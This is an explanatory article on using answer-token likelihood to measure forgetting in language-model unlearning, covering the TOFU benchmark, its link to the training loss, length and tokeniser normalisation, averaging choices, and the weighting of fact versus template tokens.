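# Answer-token likelihood as a forgetting metric in language model unlearning

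## What the score measures and where it came from

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. With language models, the usual motives are privacy, copyright and safety. A model may have memorised someone's personal details or a novel still in copyright, and laws such as the European GDPR give people a right to have their data erased. Deleting the text and retraining from scratch would remove its influence, but this costs far too much for a large model. Researchers instead train the existing model a little further, then test whether it has forgotten the text. One common test measures the probability the model still assigns to a fixed answer it should have forgotten.

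A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program samples a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. To score a chosen answer to a question, researchers multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each answer token, given the question and the answer tokens before it. The product, called the sequence probability, is the chance of sampling exactly that answer. Most studies instead use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers do not score low merely because of their length. Papers list this normalised score as "Probability" or "Forget Prob."

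Unlearning research divides the training data in two. The forget set holds the examples that the model should lose, and the retain set holds the rest. The standard of success is a model retrained on only the retain set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the aim as making the unlearned model behave like this retrained one. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, call the retrained model the gold model. Nobody outside the developer can build it for a commercial model, because the data are too large to train on again and often closed to outside auditors (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, 2025). Much of the field therefore works on artificial tasks small enough to make retraining practical.

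### The TOFU benchmark

The best known of these tasks is *TOFU*, a "task of fictitious unlearning" from January 2024 (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. Because the authors are fictitious, a model can learn about them only from this dataset, and the researchers control exactly how much of it any model is trained on.

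In a trial batch of 50 invented authors, GPT-4 put most of the birth years between 1970 and 1980, with many in 1975, and often used the words "echoes", "shadows" and "tides" in the book titles. A model with similar tendencies could have guessed some of the answers without being trained on them. For the final version, the researchers specified each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and seeded the book titles with words from real ones.

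They then fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 200 authors. On ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, Llama's answers scored 0.36 before this training and 0.98 after it. The task is to make such a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data). The retrained model is the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. The models learn all the facts during fine-tuning, so the benchmark does not test the removal of anything learned in pretraining. Maini and colleagues count this as a limitation that they accepted by design.

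One of the invented authors is Carmen Montenegro. For the question "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?", the reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction."

### Scoring an answer the model never writes

To score this pair, a program feeds the model the question followed by the whole reference answer. For each token in the answer, it reads the probability the model assigns to that token given the text before it. After "the genre of", for example, it looks up the probability of "Historical". Even if the model would have written "Romance" there, the program supplies "Historical" and goes on to look up "Fiction". This procedure is called teacher forcing. The model only assigns probabilities to the reference tokens and never generates an answer of its own.

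Much of the score's popularity comes from its convenience. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, note that teacher-forced evaluation requires only standard forward passes. One pass covers every token of the answer, whereas generation produces one token at a time. Because nothing is sampled, the same model and string give the same score each time, apart from rounding. The score is also continuous. On the Montenegro question, a researcher can plot each step as the probability of the reference answer falls from 0.95 to 0.12, while a right-or-wrong mark can only change from one to the other.

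Answer-token likelihood doesn't require anyone to judge the output either. Using a judge adds work. *GRACE* also grades forgetting with a language model that scores each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers had to run two more judges on a subset of the results and measure their agreement. On one of the six criteria, how far a reply deviates from the forgotten answer, agreement was low enough that they inspected replies by hand.

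A better reason to use the score than convenience is that a model can stop giving an answer without losing it. Maini and colleagues describe a model that starts to answer wrongly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, yet assigns the old answer the same probability as before. They call this an illusion of forgetting, and a measure based only on the generated text would miss it.

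In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse questions about the forget set. Its replies no longer resembled the reference answers, but those answers still scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.95 before the refusal training. A second measure, which is higher when the model needs less of the answer to complete the rest, also stayed high, at 0.71. The likelihood therefore reflected retained knowledge that was not visible in the replies. Qiu and colleagues make the more general point that next-token probability can indicate latent knowledge, and they treat a higher value as a sign of stronger retention.

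### The score is the training loss in another form

The same score has an awkward relation to the way models learn and unlearn. When Maini and colleagues fine-tune on TOFU, they minimise the average negative log-probability of the answer tokens, with the question and the earlier answer tokens supplied. Write $p_i$ for the probability of the $i$-th of $n$ answer tokens. The loss on one answer and the score of that answer are then

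$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{score} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)^{1/n} = e^{-\ell}.$$

An answer that scores 0.95 has a loss $\ell$ of about 0.05, and one that scores 0.12 has a loss of about 2.1. Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, the reciprocal of the score. For a single answer, any one of the three determines the other two. This can fail only for averages over many answers, because the mean of $e^{-\ell}$ need not equal $e$ raised to minus the mean loss.

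Gradient ascent, the oldest baseline for unlearning language models, maximises this loss on the forget set. As Zhang and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning, training lowered the loss on these examples, so raising it should approximately undo the training. Gradient ascent thus lowers the probability of the reference answers, which is what the evaluation then measures. In TOFU, unlearning and evaluation use the same questions and the same answer strings.

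So a low score after gradient ascent shows first of all that the optimisation worked. The score would be low whether the model had lost the fact about Carmen Montenegro, learned to avoid one sentence about her, or stopped working. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that training can always raise the loss further, either by lowering the target token's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens until the target's probability collapses. Neither has to change what the model could say about Montenegro in different wording.

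The objective also has no lower bound, because the logarithm of an answer's probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gives this as the reason models produce gibberish after such training, even when a second term in the loss rewards legible text on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues explain the speed of the damage with a simple classifier, in which the gradient from an example stays the same size after the model has unlearned it, so the model keeps moving away from where it started. On TOFU, they saw the model's general usefulness drop quickly to zero, while its resemblance to the retrained model on the forget set improved briefly and then fell. The answer likelihood can keep falling throughout such a collapse, which the metric counts as better forgetting.

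A model retrained without the forgotten data still gives some probability to a sentence about Carmen Montenegro and historical fiction, since the sentence is good English and the genre is a plausible guess. Gradient ascent instead pushes that probability toward zero. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) tested this mismatch on image classifiers by comparing their predictions after ascent with those of models that never had the forgotten images. On most sets of images, ascent either broke the classifier or left it nearly unchanged. The objection also applies to language models because it concerns the training objective rather than the kind of data.

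Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is the main attempt to tame the method. Zhang and colleagues compare the current probability of the answer, $\pi_\theta$, with its probability under the model before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and minimise

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

averaged over the forget set, where $\beta$ is a constant that the researcher chooses. At the start the ratio is one and the push equals that of gradient ascent. With $\beta$ set to 1, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely receives about 2 per cent of that push. As $\beta$ goes to zero the fading disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. The gentler push pays off: NPO gave the first reasonable results on forgetting half of TOFU, when earlier methods were struggling with a tenth. But its loss is still a function of the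 probability of the reference answer, so the worry about grading a method on its own objective remains, if in a milder form.

Di Gennaro and colleagues identify a common weakness of these losses, which specify what should become less likely but not what the model should do instead. The probability taken from the reference answer may move to a few alternatives or spread thinly over many, or the whole distribution may degrade. The score is low in all three cases.

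The score is still useful for methods like gradient ascent, which train the model directly to lower the likelihood of the answer tokens. A high score after training shows that the method failed even at this. A low score needs support from a measure that the training did not optimise.

### From one curve in a figure to a standard column

TOFU gave the score a modest role. Maini and colleagues plotted the probability of the forget-set answers during unlearning, where lower is better, alongside ROUGE and the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with a reworded correct one. Neither of the benchmark's two headline numbers, model utility and forget quality, includes that probability. Model utility combines nine measurements, all taken on data the model should keep. Forget quality comes from a statistical test of whether the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models follow the same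 distribution. The researchers decided against using absolute measures such as probability in that test.

They also warned against relying on the likelihood of a single answer. They wrote that there are many ways to phrase the same answer, so efforts to measure unlearning by the ROUGE or perplexity of one ground-truth answer "only paint an incomplete picture". The warning also applies to the score, which is the reciprocal of perplexity.

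Later work adopted the probability score more readily than it heeded the warning. Qiu and colleagues' survey of more than 180 papers lists 16 that use next-token probability or perplexity for evaluation, 19 that use the truth ratio and 47 that use ROUGE. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software framework for unlearning experiments, includes probability among the standard measures of memorisation but omits the plain version from its own ranking of unlearning methods.

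Papers from 2026 still present answer-token likelihood as evidence of forgetting. Yu and colleagues put it in the first column of their main table. The values below are for forgetting 10 per cent of TOFU. Gradient difference adds an ordinary training term on the retain set to gradient ascent.

| Model | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.951 | 0.966 |
| Retrained | 0.124 | 0.108 |
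| Gradient ascent | 0.670 | 0.814 |
| Gradient difference | 0.063 | 0.877 |
| NPO | 0.227 | 0.807 |

Gradient difference lowers the score below the retrained model's on Llama but barely changes it on Qwen. Both runs used the same objective, so the gap probably reflects how far optimisation progressed in the available steps more than a difference in what the method can remove.

Yu and colleagues criticise the field for treating a less likely answer as a forgotten one. But their own method includes a term that lowers the likelihood of the forget-set answers, and that likelihood is one of the three components of their composite forgetting measure. Removing the term lowered the composite score on Llama from 0.72 to 0.15. The term alone reached only 0.33, so the other parts of the method also contribute, but some of the measured success comes from scoring the method on a quantity it directly optimises.

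Bushipaka and colleagues build the score into a measure they call forget quality. They take the name from TOFU, but their measure combines ROUGE with answer probability on the forget set and doesn't use a retrained model. All four unlearning methods they tried score between 0.95 and 1.00 on it. Gradient difference, which optimises the likelihood directly, scores highest, at 0.99 or more, but its model utility on Llama 3.1 8B is between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on how they selected the data. SimNPO, a length-normalised relative of NPO, has slightly lower forget quality and keeps utility between 0.46 and 0.53.

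*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) uses the probability more carefully, restricting it to informative tokens and ranking methods by how close they come to the retrained model's score. On the 10 per cent task, the original model scores 0.985 and the retrained one 0.422. Gradient ascent ends at 0.579 and NPO at 0.543. A method that ends at 0.362 is also penalised, because its score is below the retrained model's.

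## Computing the score and correcting for answer length

The score takes only a few lines of code to compute, but it depends on several implementation choices, so two programs can give the same model quite different scores for the same answer.

### From a question to a score

The program first puts the question into the model's input format. For chat models, this format includes markers showing where the user's message ends and the reply begins, and often a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The program then appends the reference answer and converts the whole text into tokens.

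One forward pass produces a probability distribution at every position in the text. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, point out that the model's state at one position predicts the token at the next. The probability of the first answer token therefore comes from the last position of the prompt, and the score doesn't use the distribution at the last position of the answer. Without this one-position shift, the program would look up every token in the wrong distribution.

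The program takes the logarithm of each answer token's probability and adds them up. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, but it avoids a practical problem: 400 tokens at 0.1 each have a product of $10^{-400}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens and reversing the sign gives the mean loss, and exponentiating minus the mean loss gives the score. With $n$ answer tokens of probability $p_i$, as before, the quantities are

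$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i,\qquad S=e^{L}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\qquad \ell=-\frac{L}{n},\qquad s=e^{-\ell}=S^{1/n},\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{\ell}=\frac{1}{s}.$$

Here $S$ is the sequence probability and $s$ the normalised answer probability. Suppose the reference answer about Carmen Montenegro were just "Historical Fiction." and the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, made three tokens of it. If the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the results would be:

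| Quantity | How to get it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities, $L$ | add the three logarithms | −1.02 |
| Sequence probability, $S$ | $e^{L}$ | 0.36 |
| Mean loss, $\ell$ | $-L/3$ | 0.34 |
| Normalised answer probability, $s$ | $e^{-\ell}$ | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | $e^{\ell}$ | 1.41 |

Getting from the normalised score back to the sequence probability takes the token count: 0.71 to the third power is 0.36.

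The last step is to average over the questions in the forget set. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) describe the usual order. They convert each answer's loss into a probability and then take the mean of the probabilities.

These calculations require the probabilities a model assigns to text the researcher supplies, which a chat window doesn't provide. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, a guide to the company's evaluation software, explains how to get them from a model running on a server. The request must enable log-probabilities and an option called "echo", which makes the server return the input text with its probabilities. The guide specifies a completions endpoint, which continues raw text, and rules out a chat endpoint, so a researcher scoring a chat model has to add the chat markers to the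 text by hand.

### Why the raw product penalises long answers

Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, none of which exceeds one, so adding tokens can only lower it. If each token has a probability of 0.90, a 4-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.66, a 40-token answer 0.015, and a 400-token passage about $5\times10^{-19}$, even though the model predicts each token equally well in all three. Sorting a forget set by sequence probability would therefore largely sort it by length.

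The opposite case is just as instructive. Take one answer of 40 tokens at 0.90 each and another of 4 tokens at 0.35 each:

| | 40 tokens at 0.90 | 4 tokens at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.0148 | 0.0150 |
| Mean loss | 0.105 | 1.050 |
| Normalised answer probability | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Perplexity | 1.11 | 2.86 |

Both answers have a sequence probability of about 1.5 per cent, which is how often the model would write each one word for word. Their normalised scores differ because the model assigns a probability close to 1 to every token in the long answer and a much lower probability to every token in the short one.

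Maini and colleagues normalise for answer length and call the step common practice. It matters for their forget set because TOFU answers range from a short sentence to several clauses. Without the root, the short answers would account for nearly all of the average.

After normalisation, the score no longer reflects how much text the model has to get right. A score of 0.90 means a 66 per cent chance of verbatim output for a 4-token answer and a 1.5 per cent chance for a 40-token answer. Changes in the score are just as hard to interpret without the length. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers the sequence probability of a 40-token answer from 12.9 to 1.5 per cent, almost ninefold, but that of a 4-token answer only from 81 to 66 per cent. The root also averages out differences between tokens, which is a drawback when only a few of them express the fact.

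The per-token score is the right measure for comparing how well a model predicts answers of different lengths, or for averaging over them. The unnormalised probability is right for measuring the risk that a model will reproduce a phone number or a paragraph from a novel exactly, because that risk shrinks as the text gets longer.

Length normalisation cannot change which of two models scores higher on a single answer, since both scores use the same $n$, but it can change which scores higher on average over several answers. Suppose the forget set holds one 4-token answer and one 40-token answer. Model A assigns probability 0.60 to each token of the short answer and 0.90 to each token of the long one, while model B assigns 0.70 to every token in both. A retains more of the forget set by the average normalised score (0.75 against 0.70), but B retains more by the average sequence probability (0.120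 against 0.072), because the long answer contributes very little to that average.

Length also enters through the training objective. The ratio in the NPO loss compares the probabilities of the whole answer, without taking a root to correct for length. Lee and colleagues ran NPO with its constant $\beta$ at 0.1. If unlearning has halved the probability of every token at that setting, a 4-token answer still carries 86 per cent of its initial weight in the training update, while a 40-token answer carries 12 per cent. Both normalised scores have halved, but NPO has almost stopped lowering the long answer's probability. NPO can therefore leave long answers with higher scores than short ones, and an average over a forget set of mixed lengths can hide this difference. SimNPO divides the log-probability by the answer's length, so its updates weaken according to the per-token score.

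### Tokens, characters or bytes

Dividing by the number of tokens makes the score depend on the tokeniser. Suppose two models both give an 18-letter English answer a sequence probability of 1.5 per cent, but one tokeniser splits it into 4 tokens and the other into 8. The first model scores 0.35 and the second 0.59, although they are equally likely to write the answer.

A researcher who compares an unlearned model with a retrained copy of the same model can ignore tokeniser differences, because both use the same tokeniser. Comparing models from different families is riskier. Yu and colleagues report results for Llama and Qwen, and each unlearned model is best compared with the retrained model of its own family, since a gap between 0.124 and 0.108 could come partly from how the two tokenisers split the text. Comparing older and newer TOFU results requires the same caution. Dorna and colleagues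 replaced the benchmark's original Llama-2 and Phi-1.5 models with Llama 3 models, partly because users had run into tokenisation problems. Llama 3 has a much larger vocabulary than Llama 2 and usually needs fewer tokens for the same text.

Dividing by the length of the text in bytes or characters, instead of tokens, removes this dependence. In the example above, both models score 0.79 per byte. This score looks high only because the loss is divided among more bytes than tokens, so per-byte scores can't be compared with per-token scores. Byte and character counts are the same for plain English, but in the standard encoding an accented letter takes two bytes and a Korean syllable takes three, so per-byte and per-character scores differ for other languages.

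EleutherAI's note *multiple choice normalization* compares four scores for ranking the options in a multiple-choice test: the raw log-probability, the log-probability divided by the number of tokens, the log-probability divided by the number of bytes, and a score that uses the probability of the answer without the question. EleutherAI's popular evaluation program reports the byte-length version as its standard normalised accuracy. *Probability Metric + New Normalization*, a change to the open-source evaluation library lighteval, reports that dividing by tokens worked better than dividing by bytes in most languages other than English. Both findings concern picking the right option from a list, so they are only indirect evidence about which correction best detects forgetting.

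The fourth score corrects for something other than length. It subtracts the log-probability of the answer on its own from its log-probability after the question:

$$\text{lift}=\ln P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\ln P(\text{answer}).$$

This correction measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. EleutherAI notes that it requires an extra call to the model, and that GPT-3's developers used it for three test sets and justified the choice only by better results. The lighteval developers recommend a correction of this kind for tasks whose answers contain unlikely tokens.

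Many answers in TOFU are improbable to a model that hasn't seen them, because its invented authors have unusual names, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Lift, which is the answer's log-probability with the question minus its log-probability without it, would separate the rarity of the name from its link to the question. But lift has a serious weakness as a measure of forgetting, because it doesn't change when unlearning lowers both log-probabilities equally. For example, an answer with a log-probability of −4.2 with the question and −20 without it has a lift of 15.8. If unlearning lowers both by 10, the model becomes about 22,000 times less likely to give the answer, but the lift is still 15.8. Lift is better suited to measuring whether the model still connects the answer to this particular question.

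Lee and colleagues also correct for how repetitive the text is by dividing the loss by the size of the answer after compression with zlib, a standard file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well and is easy for any language model to predict, so a low loss on it is weak evidence that the model was trained on it. They use this measure to test whether a text was in the training data, which is a different task from tracking the probability of an answer.

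### The prompt and the end of the answer

The score is conditional on everything before the answer, so changing the prompt changes the score. A model that learned about the TOFU authors from questions inside chat markers may give the same answer a lower probability after a bare "Question:" and "Answer:". This drop looks just like forgetting, even though the model has forgotten nothing. To avoid this, researchers have to score the original, unlearned and retrained models in the same format, preferably the one they used for fine-tuning.

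Dorna and colleagues found that users of existing benchmark code often had to rewrite the formatting and tokenisation by hand for each new model, which they call tedious and error-prone. Their framework, OpenUnlearning, adds the system prompt and special tokens that each chat model requires, and can place worked examples before the question. This helps laboratories using the same configuration get the same score. However, users still choose the configuration, and a score with worked examples in the prompt is not comparable to one without them.

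The prompt also includes the question. Dorna and colleagues were concerned that TOFU inflates results by reusing its training questions, so they used paraphrased questions to compare metrics and unlearning methods.

A smaller source of error is the spacing between the prompt and the answer. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word after it, so " Carmen" with a leading space and "Carmen" without one are different tokens. If the prompt already ends in a space, the program may score a first token that did not appear in that position during fine-tuning. This has little effect on the score of a 40-token answer but can badly distort the score of a 3-token answer.

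The program also has to either count or leave out the end-of-answer token, the special token a model produces to stop writing. Counting it gives the probability that the reply is exactly the reference answer, while leaving it out gives the probability that the reply begins with the reference answer.

The effect of counting the end token depends on the answer's length and the end token's probability. The three tokens of "Historical Fiction." scored 0.71 earlier. If the end token has probability 0.99, counting it raises the score to 0.77, although the sequence probability falls slightly, from 0.360 to 0.356. If unlearning has made the model likely to continue past the answer, and the end token has probability 0.01, the score drops to 0.24, even though the probabilities of the tokens that name the genre have not changed. For a 40-token answer that scores 0.90 without the end token, the same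 two end-token probabilities would give 0.90 and 0.81.

A formula that divides by "the length of the answer" doesn't specify whether that length includes the end token. A reader can check by running the code on one short answer and comparing the number of scored positions with the number of visible tokens.

### Averaging over questions

Scores of 0.9 and 0.001 on two questions have an arithmetic mean of 0.45, which suggests a half-forgotten forget set, and a geometric mean of 0.03, which suggests a forgotten one. Neither mean shows that the model has kept one answer and lost the other.

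The geometric mean often appears without anyone choosing it. Training software usually reports the average loss, and a researcher who exponentiates minus that average gets the geometric mean of the scores. The arithmetic mean requires a conversion for each answer before the averaging. A further possibility is to pool all tokens in the forget set and divide the total loss by the total token count, as researchers commonly do when they report perplexity on a long text. Long answers then weigh more. The 40-token and 4-token answers from the earlier example give three different results:

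| Order of averaging | Result |
|---|---|
| Score each answer, then take the arithmetic mean | 0.63 |
| Average the two losses, then exponentiate | 0.56 |
| Pool all 44 tokens, then exponentiate | 0.83 |

Maini and colleagues average the training loss over the tokens in each answer and then across answers, so every answer counts equally. Pooling the tokens from all answers for evaluation would instead give longer answers more weight.

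For a forget set, the arithmetic mean is safer than the geometric mean, because a few collapsed answers can pull the geometric mean close to zero. If unlearning pushes the probability of half the answers to one in a million and leaves the rest at 0.9, the geometric mean is below 0.001, while the arithmetic mean is still 0.45. Gradient ascent, the method that most needs checking, produces such extreme values, so the geometric mean would overstate how much it forgets.

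The arithmetic mean can also hide answers that the model still remembers. The 10 per cent TOFU task has 400 questions. Suppose 40 answers still score 0.95 and the other 360 score 0.05. The mean is 0.14, close to the 0.124 that Yu and colleagues report for a retrained Llama, yet the model still knows 40 answers almost word for word. Only the distribution of scores, or at least the number above some threshold, would reveal them.

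Averaging can also happen within a single question. Lee and colleagues take the geometric mean of the scores for several paraphrases of an answer. Three paraphrases scoring 0.6, 0.6 and 0.001 then get a combined score of 0.07, although two of them are quite likely under the model. The highest of the three scores would be more informative for a researcher looking for any wording that survived.

The benchmark's model utility uses yet another average, the harmonic mean. Maini and colleagues combine nine measurements this way, three of them probabilities, so that one very poor result pulls the score down sharply. With eight measurements at 0.9 and one at 0.01, the harmonic mean is 0.08 and the arithmetic mean is 0.80. This is sensible when high values are good. But low values are good for forget-set probabilities, so a single forgotten answer could make the average low even if the model still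 assigned high probability to the rest.

### Different formulas under the same name

Papers that cite TOFU don't all give the same formula for the probability of a forget-set answer. Maini and colleagues give the $n$-th root of the sequence probability. Datta and colleagues give the equivalent $e^{-\ell}$, as do Lee and colleagues. Dorna and colleagues give only the probability of the answer given the question, with no correction for length. They probably left out the root as shorthand, since Lee and colleagues took the metric from their framework.

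The size of published scores also helps show whether they are raw products or geometric means. If the retrained Llama's 0.124 were a raw product, the model would have to assign a probability of about 0.95 per token to a typical 40-token answer, which is implausible for a model that had never seen the facts. A geometric mean of 0.124 is plausible for such a model.

The disagreements are larger for the questions about real authors and world facts, which test whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge. These questions are multiple-choice. The text of the TOFU paper defines the score as the correct answer's share of the total probability of all options, without correcting for length, but a summary table in the same paper lists the length-normalised probability of the correct answer. If the correct option has four tokens with probability 0.6 each and the only wrong option has one token with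 probability 0.2, the score is 0.39 by the text's definition and 0.60 by the table's. Taking per-token roots before computing the share would give 0.75.

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) divides the correct answer's root by the sum of the four wrong answers' roots only. If the correct answer's root is 0.6 and each wrong answer's is 0.1, this formula gives 1.5, while the correct answer's share of the total is 0.6. Maini and colleagues describe their measure as always lying between zero and one, but this version can exceed one. Since these scores enter model utility, two papers using different formulas could report different utility for the same model.

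The definition of the truth ratio varies most. Maini and colleagues divide the arithmetic mean of the wrong answers' normalised probabilities by the normalised probability of the reworded correct answer. Pang and colleagues use a geometric mean in the numerator. If one wrong answer scores 0.4, four score 0.01 each, and the reworded correct answer scores 0.1, the arithmetic version gives 0.88 and the wrong answers appear almost as likely as the correct one. The geometric version gives 0.21, and the correct answer appears much more likely.

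Other papers change the form of the ratio as well. Dorna and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues after them, divide the correct answer's probability by the sum of the correct and wrong ones, so that a high value means retained knowledge. Datta and colleagues take the ratio or its inverse, whichever is smaller. For two simple cases the three forms give:

| Form of the truth ratio | Correct 0.4, wrong 0.1 | Correct 0.1, wrong 0.4 |
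|---|---|---|
| Wrong divided by correct | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Correct divided by the sum of both | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Smaller of the ratio and its inverse | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last form cannot distinguish a model that favours the truth from one that favours a falsehood equally strongly. Dorna and colleagues attribute that form to Maini and colleagues, but the latter's paper gives the plain ratio for the forget set. A truth ratio of 0.25 can therefore mean that a model prefers the correct answer by four to one, the wrong one by four to one, or, in the form Dorna and colleagues use, the wrong one by three to one.

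## Which tokens of the answer carry the fact

In the reference answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", only the last two words answer the question. These are the fact tokens, which contain the information the model should forget. The other words are template tokens, which repeat the question or complete the sentence.

The standard score, which *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes as the model's average likelihood per token, treats both kinds alike. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens carry the fact, the score $s$ combines the geometric means of the two groups:

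$$\ln s=\frac{k}{n}\,\ln s_{\text{fact}}+\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\ln s_{\text{template}}.$$

Suppose the tokeniser makes 12 tokens of the Montenegro answer and two of them carry the genre. The fact then has one sixth of the weight. Two unlearned models might give these results:

| Model | Each template token | Each fact token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing suppressed, fact intact | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
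| Phrasing intact, fact gone | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

Ranking by this score puts the two models in the wrong order. The model that retains the genre scores below the 0.124 that Yu and colleagues report for a retrained Llama, so the genre would look thoroughly unlearned.

### How little of an answer is fact

One sixth is not an unusually small share. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured the share on RWKU, where a model has to forget real public figures, and on MUSE, where it has to forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. Fact tokens, which they call knowledge tokens, made up 9.3 to 9.8 per cent of the original model's replies on RWKU and 15.0 to 17.1 per cent on MUSE. The lower figure in each range is for the forget set.

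These figures come from replies that the model wrote itself, so the share could differ in a fixed reference answer. But many TOFU answers are just as wordy. For example, the answer about the jobs of Montenegro's parents starts with a remark that both had respectable professions, and the jobs themselves, waiter or waitress and optometrist, come after it.

If fact tokens make up 9.3 per cent of the answer, a model that assigns a probability of 0.95 to each template token and 0.01 to each fact token would still score 0.62. At 15 per cent, it would score 0.48. Either score could be mistaken for partial recall, although the model has lost the fact and can only predict the wording around it.

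### When unlearning removes the phrasing and leaves the name

The opposite error, a low score when the model retains the fact, also occurs. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found it in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* while studying why forgotten answers return after further training on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TOFU and then made it unlearn ten of the fictitious authors, focusing on the questions that ask for an author's full name.

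One of these questions asks who was born in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956. The reference answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", gives the date in words, and ends with the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Yoon and colleagues count the name as keyword tokens and everything before it as template tokens. The split depends on the question, since the birthplace would be the fact if the question asked where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The split is also slightly rough, because the template tokens give the date as 8 September, while 08/09 in the question could also mean 9 August.

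They then tracked the ratio of the average loss on each group:

$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}.$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the training suppressed the phrasing more than the names. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the rigid form of the data. Nearly all the name questions follow one template, and nearly all the answers follow another, so the updates for different authors reinforce each other on the shared phrasing, while each name appears in only a few examples.

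A high ratio doesn't prove that the model has retained the name. If the template loss is 6 and the keyword loss is 3, the ratio is 2, but the keyword tokens have an average probability of only about 0.05. A researcher needs both losses as well as their ratio.

Yoon and colleagues therefore tested the names directly. They asked the unlearned model each question in two ways, once as usual and once with the answer already begun, up to the word "is", so that the model only had to continue with the name. A reply counted as a leak only if it contained the exact full name.

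When given the opening of the answer, the model produced the name in about 90% of cases, far more often than without it, even though unlearning had strongly suppressed the model's ability to write the opening itself. The forget set covers only ten authors, so 90% probably means nine names. The sample is small, but the result is hard to explain unless the model still linked the birth details to the names.

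When the program computes the likelihood score under teacher forcing, it also supplies the true opening, as in this experiment, before it reads the probability of the name. The name's token probabilities therefore already show that the model still knows Al-Kuwaiti's name, but this evidence disappears when the program averages them with those of a long, suppressed template.

*Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar case in a model that answers questions about photographs. After gradient ascent on an answer about a person's birthplace, the model's predictions for the answer's phrasing degenerated into "This am", but its predictions for "C" and "open", the tokens that begin "Copenhagen", remained largely intact.

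#### Varying the questions

If rigid phrasing causes the imbalance, varied phrasing should reduce it. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the name questions in many forms and discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. One new version asks whether the reader knows which person born in Kuwait City on that date later became an author. The answer in this example keeps its old wording.

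After the model was unlearned on the varied questions, the loss ratio settled near 1. When given the opening, the model produced the name in 30% of cases at step 25 and in none after that, and supplying the opening no longer made a difference. The model also forgot in fewer steps.

Unlearning on the varied questions did less damage to the model's knowledge of the authors it was supposed to keep. The average answer probability on the retain set was 0.0604, compared with 0.0042 after unlearning on the original questions, and the ROUGE score was 0.41, compared with 0.10. Even 0.0604 is very low for facts the model should still know. The answers in the forget and retain sets share much of their phrasing, which probably explains part of the damage.

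#### Which tokens change depends on the method

Xu and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. Using 300 questions about Stephen King from RWKU, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after unlearning with RULE, a reinforcement-learning method. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. It averaged 0.770 where the model was about to write a fact token and 0.246 elsewhere. Their own method, which rewards and penalises individual tokens, widened the gap, averaging 1.133 before fact tokens and 0.219 elsewhere.

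The two results are compatible because the methods, data and measures differ. RULE trains on replies that the model generates itself and starts from a model already trained to refuse. Yoon and colleagues used methods that lower the probability of fixed answers with nearly identical openings. KL divergence reflects any change in the distribution, while the loss depends only on the probability of the reference token. So a researcher can't assume that unlearning affects the phrasing more than the facts, or the reverse, without measuring both groups of tokens.

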